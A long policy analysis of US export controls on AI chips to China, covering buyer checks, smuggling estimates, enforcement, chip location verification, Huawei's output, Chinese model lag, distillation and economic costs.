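Suppose Northquay Cloud, an invented company in Singapore, orders 250 servers with a total of 2,000 B200s for a data center near Manila. At $400,000 per server, the order is worth $100 million. Shipping to the Philippines does not by itself require a license, so the seller can ship without one if Northquay has no Chinese parent and does not plan to rent too many of the chips to Chinese companies.

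| Check | What the seller finds | What the seller should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Northquay belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands and won't name its owners | Stop |
| Date of incorporation | It dates from 2024 and used to make mobile games | Ask for references and earlier contracts |
| Capacity | It has leased 1.2 megawatts | Stop |
| Address | It wants delivery to a forwarder's warehouse at the port | Refuse that address |
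| Verification | It offers photographs but no visits | Stop |

The refusal to name an owner and the shortage of power are each enough to end the sale. The 2,000 B200s need about 4 megawatts including cooling, and the site could run only 600 of them. If Northquay says it is still negotiating for more space, the seller can deliver 600 chips once the other problems are solved and wait for the second lease before sending more.

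The company's age and its history in games are not enough reason to stop the order. CoreWeave, now a large American cloud company, started by mining cryptocurrency. A rule against every new company would protect established operators without catching a smuggler who buys an old shell company.

The seller can go ahead with the sale if Northquay later proves that its owner is a Filipino telephone company, leases enough power, accepts delivery at the data center and lets an engineer read the serial numbers. The seller still needs to know who the tenants are, because the order contains six times the computing power that the remote access rule lets Northquay supply to Chinese companies.

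Photographs are weak evidence, and inspectors can be fooled even when they visit. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, inspectors mistook rows of empty machines for real servers. An inspector should choose which servers to open, switch them on, and compare the chips' own serial numbers with the sales records.

### Estimates of how many chips China has obtained

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimates that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate is based on public reports of smuggling, which miss well-hidden operations but may also repeat sellers' false claims about chips they had in stock.

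The research institute Epoch AI made a larger estimate in 2026, based on evidence about diverted servers and the Chinese resale market. Its median was about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of about 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100 equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one B200 counts as more than two.

SemiAnalysis gave the highest estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. It first published the figure in an article on Huang's resignation, and Nanos and colleagues repeated it on December 4. They gave no range and did not fully explain how they calculated it. Their general method is to compare the GPUs leaving factories with those in known data centers outside China. The gap could include smuggled chips, but also chips in warehouses or unreported data centers.

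The public part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which the researchers think only AI servers can explain.

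They estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be roughly 220,000 GPUs. If all were B200s, they would need about 0.44 gigawatts, less than a third of the headline figure. The rest of that figure depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data, which the company sells to subscribers.

| Estimate | Period | Size | Rough power if all were H100s |
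|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 0.18 gigawatts |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 0.86 gigawatts |
| Nanos and colleagues | Not stated | More than 1.5 gigawatts | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

The last column assumes 1.3 kilowatts per H100, excluding cooling. On this common scale, the estimates are closer than they look. CNAS counted a single year, Epoch AI counted everything up to the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year later. The SemiAnalysis figure of 1.5 gigawatts is also within Epoch AI's range, about 0.4 to 2.1 gigawatts under the same assumption.

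However, SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts is a poor measure of China's computing power unless we know which chips it covers. That much power would run about 1.1 million H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each, or 750,000 B200s at 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. Those B200s would have the TPP of about 1.7 million H100s.

All three estimates cover chips that went to China. Rented chips would be easier to count in principle, because data centers know their tenants, but contracts are private and subsidiaries like Spring hide the names. The Megaspeed and Nscale records can't be scaled up to a total because each covers a single company. Some of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs may have been rented out and others smuggled, but nobody can say how many of each until investigators account for them.

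The evidence supports an estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, but not a precise number. Except for the case involving an alleged $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, the prosecuted cases are far too small to confirm the higher estimates. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is reexports from the United States. If they are right, stricter checks in Southeast Asia will miss much of the trade, and the Texas and Florida cases are more typical than Megaspeed.

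### BIS's staff, budget and penalties

BIS has few people to inspect foreign data centers. Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025 that a single BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the agency's budget from about $191 million in 2025 to about $235 million in 2026, which is about 5 percent of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia hardware. The budget also has to pay for controls on every other civilian product with military uses.

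The Megaspeed investigation also shows how slow a case can be. Commerce opened it in 2024, the year Megaspeed's assets reached $3 billion, but didn't ask Nvidia for sales records until May 2025. With more staff, investigators might have asked for them before most of the servers arrived. Grunewald and Fist's estimate suggests that a year's delay could let tens of thousands of chips through.

The Commerce and Justice departments counter that, under the Trump administration, 17 defendants in six investigations have faced charges over billions of dollars' worth of smuggled semiconductors. They also claim an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties across all export control cases compared with the Biden administration, but don't give the amounts or periods. That claim is hard to reconcile with the $300 million that the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023, under Biden, because eighteen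 times that penalty alone would be $5.4 billion.

A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. That may deter an executive in California, but it is much less likely to deter a trader in Shenzhen whom US agents can't arrest. A fine also does little to deter a shell company that has already passed on the chips and the money. These penalties work best against server makers and cloud companies with something to lose, which therefore have a reason to check buyers carefully. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill in Congress, would reward whistleblowers, who may learn of a diversion long before an inspector does.

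### Checking a chip's location remotely

Location verification would let a seller keep checking where a chip is after delivery. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, which is about 3,800 kilometers away.

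A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner. As long as the key stays inside the chip, a cheap computer left in Singapore can't reply in its place. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not one building in an industrial park from another.

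Nvidia plans to require location verification from cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has given no start date. The verification tool covers 100,000 GPUs, according to the headline, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly acquired.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for controlled chips before export. It would also require exporters to tell BIS about credible signs of diversion. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. A law would still be useful because Nvidia can change its own policy at any time, and that policy does not bind AMD.

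Verification has limits that better technology won't remove. A smuggler can disconnect a chip from the internet, and the seller then learns only that it has stopped responding. That is a useful warning, but someone still has to visit the site, and BIS has few people to send. Location checks also would not have flagged the B200s that ByteDance used in Norway, because the chips were where Nscale said they were.

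### Objections to location verification

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that chips should have no built-in kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile governments would look for ways to use them. This argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a location check, which only requires the chip to sign a number and gives nobody control of it. Still, any new code that handles messages from outside can have flaws, so independent researchers should be able to inspect it before BIS requires it.

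Customers may also dislike telling an American company where their machines are. A bank or a defense ministry has good reasons to keep that private, and monitoring software could also reveal how heavily the machines are used. A system that reported only that a chip is within a certain distance of a server would reduce the problem. Nvidia would often learn little from such a report, because it already knows the delivery address of many large orders.

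Some clusters are kept offline for security reasons, so sellers would have to rely on inspections to check them. This exception would need close supervision because smugglers would want to claim it too.

The equipment should cost little. Running 100 servers around the world to track chips, at $20,000 each per year, would cost a company $2 million a year, about the price of five of the AI servers it was tracking. Lost sales could cost far more, because buyers in the Gulf might prefer a Huawei chip to one that reports its location to a company in California. But a buyer that can prove where its chips are would have a better case for a US license.

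## Whether chip controls have slowed frontier AI in China

Chip controls could hold back AI in China by leaving Chinese developers with less computing power, delaying their best models, limiting military use, or limiting how many people Chinese companies can serve. The evidence that China has less computing power is strong. Chinese models also come out months after comparable American ones, but the controls are only one reason for that. By late 2026 some Chinese companies were visibly short of chips for serving users. The evidence on military use is thin and suggests little effect.

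Measuring these gaps doesn't show how much of them the controls caused. That would require comparing China's progress with what it would have been if China could buy chips freely, and most of the measurements start after the controls began in October 2022.

### The gap in computing power

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Other researchers compare total processing performance (TPP) instead. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software.

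Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. This October 2026 estimate relies on customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) put Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The lower figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI thinks make up about a third of China's total.

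Other estimates of the American advantage range from 5:1 to 9:1. The analyst Dan Wang estimates roughly 7:1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) estimates 9:1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. The estimates differ partly because people count chips differently. For example, a chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents can count as Malaysian or Chinese.

The controls explain only part of the gap in computing power between Chinese and US companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make computing power about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites public reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies did in 2025. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies would get about 16 percent as much computing power, or 1 ÷ (4 × 1.6). That is close to the gap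 in Epoch AI's customs data, and most of it comes from lower spending.

The controls cause some of the low spending, because ByteDance can't buy chips that nobody is allowed to sell it. But Chinese companies also have less to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

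### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2026 based on how much memory it could get for each chip model.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
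| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Both versions of the 950 have a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100. The older 910C reaches about 0.8 of an H100, because it has larger dies and many of them reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei's total is therefore about (1,070,000 × 0.5) + (430,000 × 0.8), or 880,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent at the edge of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

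The split between models is uncertain, though the *Wall Street Journal* separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. The comparison probably makes Huawei look stronger than it is, because its less mature software gets less out of each chip.

More than two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 computing power depends on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use it up in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. The figure would be 3.2 percent if measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models.

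Chipmaking equipment is the other limit. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the Chinese foundry SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which lowers output and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, and the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

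- In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together these make a gap of nearly 200 to 1.
- By 2028 the advantage in memory falls to 11 times, but the advantage per gigabyte rises to 9 times, which leaves a gap of about 100 to 1.

If memory controls fail before equipment controls do, the equipment controls will still limit Huawei's output. Epoch AI projects that even if Chinese memory production grows very fast, Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected output in 2028.

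CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the more extreme claim that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, because a hundred times Huawei's 880,000 is 88 million, almost four times Nvidia's output in 2026.

Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to make 500,000 in 2026. If each had the TPP of an A100, they would add about 160,000 H100 equivalents. But Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and others need the same scarce HBM as Huawei, so their production can reduce Huawei's.

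China can also have large individual clusters even if its total computing power is small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that one Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world, but at 40 percent of peak speed, the Huawei data center could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. It is less certain that Huawei's software could keep so many chips working together for that long.

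### How many months behind Chinese models are

| Source | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each point since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6, going by release dates |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 |
| Wang | Leading labs, November 2026 | 6 to 9 |

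The first row comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits them to the results with this formula:

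chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then converts ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. If V4 solves a task half the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time.

How far behind V4 appears depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On a public mathematics test, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 matched models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its list before seeing the results, and two of its benchmarks were not public, so developers had less chance to prepare for them.

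CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. The model matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and did about as well as V4 on PortBench. Its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had ranked it between two much newer Claude models for coding.

Only cybersecurity results are available for Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best US models did so 20 times on average. K3 did better in a simulated attack on a company network, where it completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten tries. CAISI gave no estimate of how many months K3 lags behind US models, and results in one domain don't establish the overall gap.

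Both methods have weaknesses. Labs release models at irregular intervals, so the estimated gap depends on whether a researcher compares a Chinese model with the next American one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. The blogger scaling01 prefers the trend line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The choice can make a large difference. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight index points since January 2026, but eight points is also roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

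CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls and may have an interest in showing that they work. But its results are close to Epoch AI's, which is somewhat reassuring. Both organizations mostly compare released models, so they miss any stronger models that American labs haven't released.

Some reports describe a much smaller gap, measured as a percentage of benchmark scores. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gave Stanford University's figure of 2.7 percent in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a record low of about 3 percent. These figures can be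 accurate even if the lag is still seven months. When every good model scores above 95 percent on a test, the leader can't be far ahead on that test, even if it is much better at harder work.

China's lag is shorter than its disadvantage in computing power would suggest. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a sevenfold disadvantage should put China more than a year behind. One reason the lag is shorter, according to AI Futures Project, is that both countries divide their chips among many companies. A Chinese lab therefore competes with a company such as OpenAI or Google that has only part of the American stock. Labs that are behind can also learn from what the leaders have already tried.

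### DeepSeek as a test case

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 a month later, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about $5.6 million. That figure covers 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed rental rate of $2 per hour and excludes earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek later reported that the additional training for R1, on 512 H800s, cost about $294,000.

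DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which companies in China could buy legally until October 2023. V3 therefore shows that the 2022 limits left a serious gap. It is weaker evidence about the stricter limits that followed, because the chips predate those limits.

DeepSeek also had far more hardware than it used for one training run. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the two companies had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s.

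V4 Pro uses 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

That is almost three times V3's total but only a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. DeepSeek's progress has come much more from better methods than from larger training runs.

DeepSeek has repeatedly described a lack of computing power as a constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese labs needed up to four times as much computing power for the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. The V3.2 technical report, from December 2025, attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. With V4, DeepSeek said that a shortage of high-end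 computing power limited how many people could use the Pro version, and that prices should fall once Huawei shipped its new systems.

Huawei's chips have not fully solved the problem. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reports more success, claiming to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with claims in a leaked transcript in which Liang discusses Huawei's systems. A leaked transcript and a company's own announcement are both weak evidence, but other engineers can at least test Meituan's claim against the model's performance and published methods.

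DeepSeek's success shows that a talented lab can train a model close to the frontier with a few thousand good chips, but the company's own statements suggest that more chips would have helped.

### Why Chinese labs have stayed close

Some explanations for China's progress are that the controls did not keep chips out. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and memory before each new rule, rented computing power abroad, and bought smuggled chips. If these explain most of the progress, stricter rules should widen the gap, as supporters of the November 2026 rule expect.

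Other explanations would apply even if enforcement were perfect, and the best documented is efficiency. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a tenth of the operations Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier. V3 uses only a small part of the model for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. CAISI's tests suggest that the models have also become cheaper to run. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones and cost more. About seven months later, it found that V4 cost less than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks, though the two evaluations compared different models.

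The chip shortage gave DeepSeek a reason to work on efficiency, but so did the price of chips, which every lab has to pay. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American labs can use them too, on many more chips. Greater efficiency therefore helps a Chinese lab reach a given level of capability sooner, but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the leading labs.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps only a lab that is behind. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek. That is tiny next to the trillions of tokens used in initial training, but DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in one of the last stages of training R1, and 150,000 good answers could help a lot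 at that stage. DeepSeek has denied deliberately copying OpenAI's models for R1, and said its web data contained text that those models had written.

Distillation could also explain why Chinese models do well on some tests and badly on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests it as a reason for K3's poor results on cyberattacks. A lab can copy answers only to the questions it asks, and American companies block many questions about attacks. But training aimed at popular benchmarks would produce much the same pattern, so the test scores can't show which of the two a lab did. TIME writes that distillation may account for part of Chinese models' competitiveness.

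A lab that depends on distillation has to wait for someone else's model, so it can follow closely but can't easily take the lead. It also depends on access that American companies can restrict. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November 2026 that American labs were cracking down on distillation while the government was limiting rentals. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the distillation crackdown or the rental limits contributed more. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) already puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

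AI progress also depends on talent. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. The controls can't remove those people's skills, but they may affect where some of them choose to work. Wang thinks Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get much more computing power there.

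Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes. They also depend on each other, because a lab needs chips to run the experiments that make training more efficient, and talented people to get good results from a small number of chips.

### Serving users, and the effect of open weights

Shortages are easier to see in how Chinese companies serve their customers. In November 2026, DeepSeek limited free users' daily use and cut off their long conversations to save computing power, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tencent postponed its next model and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028.

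The remote access rule had been in force for only days when some of these reports came out, so it can't have caused all of the shortage. Demand has also grown quickly, and American companies limit their users too. But Chinese developers described the same problem before the rule. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customers' demand took up most of his team's computing power, while American labs could spend far more on research. He saw a less than 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) also covers this view.

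The controls have not prevented mass use of AI in China. ByteDance reported in December 2025 that its models processed more than 50 trillion tokens a day, about as many as Google had reported two months earlier, although the two companies' tokens may come from models of very different sizes.

Serving that many people takes a lot of hardware. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so V4 Pro needs about 9.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. An H100 running at 20 percent of its peak 8-bit speed can therefore process about 350 million tokens a day. A trillion tokens a day would take almost 2,900 H100s, and 50 trillion would take about 143,000, which is seventy times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

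DeepSeek needs chips to train a model, but once it publishes the weights, any company with chips can run it. An American cloud company can serve V4 on B200s that DeepSeek couldn't buy, and CAISI tested V4 on rented H200s and B200s. A shortage of chips in China therefore does little to stop people in Brazil or the United States from using Chinese models. The shortage may also encourage Chinese labs to publish their weights, since they can't serve the whole world themselves.

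When a Chinese lab releases a model's weights but can't serve the model itself, the hosting revenue goes to companies that have the chips. The lab loses money it could have spent on training its next model. It also has to compete with other companies that host its free weights.

This is why a gap of a few months in models can accompany a much larger gap in use. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), by Lennart Heim, predicted that China would probably match American models that year but would still have much less total computing power. By Epoch AI's and CAISI's measures, China did have much less computing power, but its models didn't catch up. Parrack expects total computing power to matter more as AI improves, because a country with nine times as many chips can run more AI researchers, experiments and AI workers across its economy. His argument is weaker if China concentrates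 its chips in one national project and the United States doesn't.

### Military use

Military projects often need only a few chips. A team that adapts an open model to plan supply routes or search satellite images may need one server, and the controls have never been tight enough to keep single servers out of China. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 97 AI chips in Chinese military purchase records, nearly all designed by American companies. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military tenders and patents still mentioned A100s and other restricted Nvidia chips, and that the military had requested DeepSeek's models in several of the tenders. Reuters couldn't establish whether the chips had reached China before the controls took effect.

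These documents show what the military wants, and sometimes what it buys, but little about how well it works. The controls could still matter for military projects that need the strongest models or very large numbers of chips. Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks hint at this, since a slightly worse model may be much less useful for tasks such as attacking well-defended networks. But K3 could already attack small, badly defended networks, and anyone can download its weights.

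### What the controls have cost American companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, examined American companies whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. It found that affected suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in stock market value around the announcements, or about $130 billion in total. The suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers but did not find replacements elsewhere, and their profits and employment fell. The study covers all kinds of technology, and most of its data come from before the AI chip controls. Stock prices also reflect investors' expectations at the time, which may have been wrong.

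The economists also cite evidence that after the controls, China innovated more and bought more from non-American suppliers of similar products. That finding supports the critics. But research and patents can increase without a comparable increase in chips, as Huawei's output in 2026 shows.

In November 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes broad chip controls, estimated that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year and lead them to cut research spending by about 24 percent. The existing controls are much less drastic, so these figures don't measure their cost.

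Nvidia's results suggest that the harm to American AI chip companies has been small so far. Its annual revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to about $216 billion three years later, even as China's share of its sales shrank. A company loses little by giving up one market when it can sell nearly every chip it makes. The loss would be much larger if supply caught up with demand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

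### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that the controls created a market for Huawei. Before 2022, Chinese companies training large models bought chips from Nvidia, whatever their government preferred. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest restrictions to hurt in the short term but to give Beijing more reason to develop its own advanced chips.

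China wanted to make its own chips before the US controls on AI chips. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, called for domestic companies to supply 70 percent of key components and materials. Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in October 2018, before the United States put it on the Entity List and four years before the AI chip controls. Beijing has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, so it would want domestic chips even without a US ban.

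The critics have a stronger argument that the controls bring customers to China's domestic chip industry. Nvidia's software became good partly because leading AI labs used it, ran into problems and reported them. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei, because the controls push more of their work onto Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular open models and have begun to train some. But Chinese developers still mostly choose Western chips for training when they can get them, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted.

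The argument is much weaker for hardware. More customers wouldn't let Huawei make more chips while it is short of memory and its foundry lacks advanced machines. Export controls partly caused both shortages. If Washington wanted to slow Chinese self-sufficiency, controls on memory and chipmaking equipment would do more than selling finished chips.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, estimates how the gap in computing power between the United States and China might change under two US policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States enforces its rules on rentals and smuggling and stops H200 sales. The table gives the estimated American advantage in 2030.

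| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The stricter policy leaves a larger gap in both columns. Critics reply that the policy itself affects how fast Chinese production grows, and therefore which column applies. If they are entirely right, and strict controls make production grow quickly while loose ones keep it slow, the gap in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict controls would still have given the United States a larger lead in the meantime, about 12 to 1 in 2027 instead of 7 to 1.

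But after 2030, the stricter policy would leave China with its own chip industry, which could keep growing without American permission, while the looser one would leave it dependent on rented chips that the United States could cut off. Strict controls therefore make sense for someone who expects the next few years to decide who leads in AI, even if the critics are right about Chinese self-sufficiency. Someone who expects the contest to last decades has more reason to worry about that self-sufficiency.
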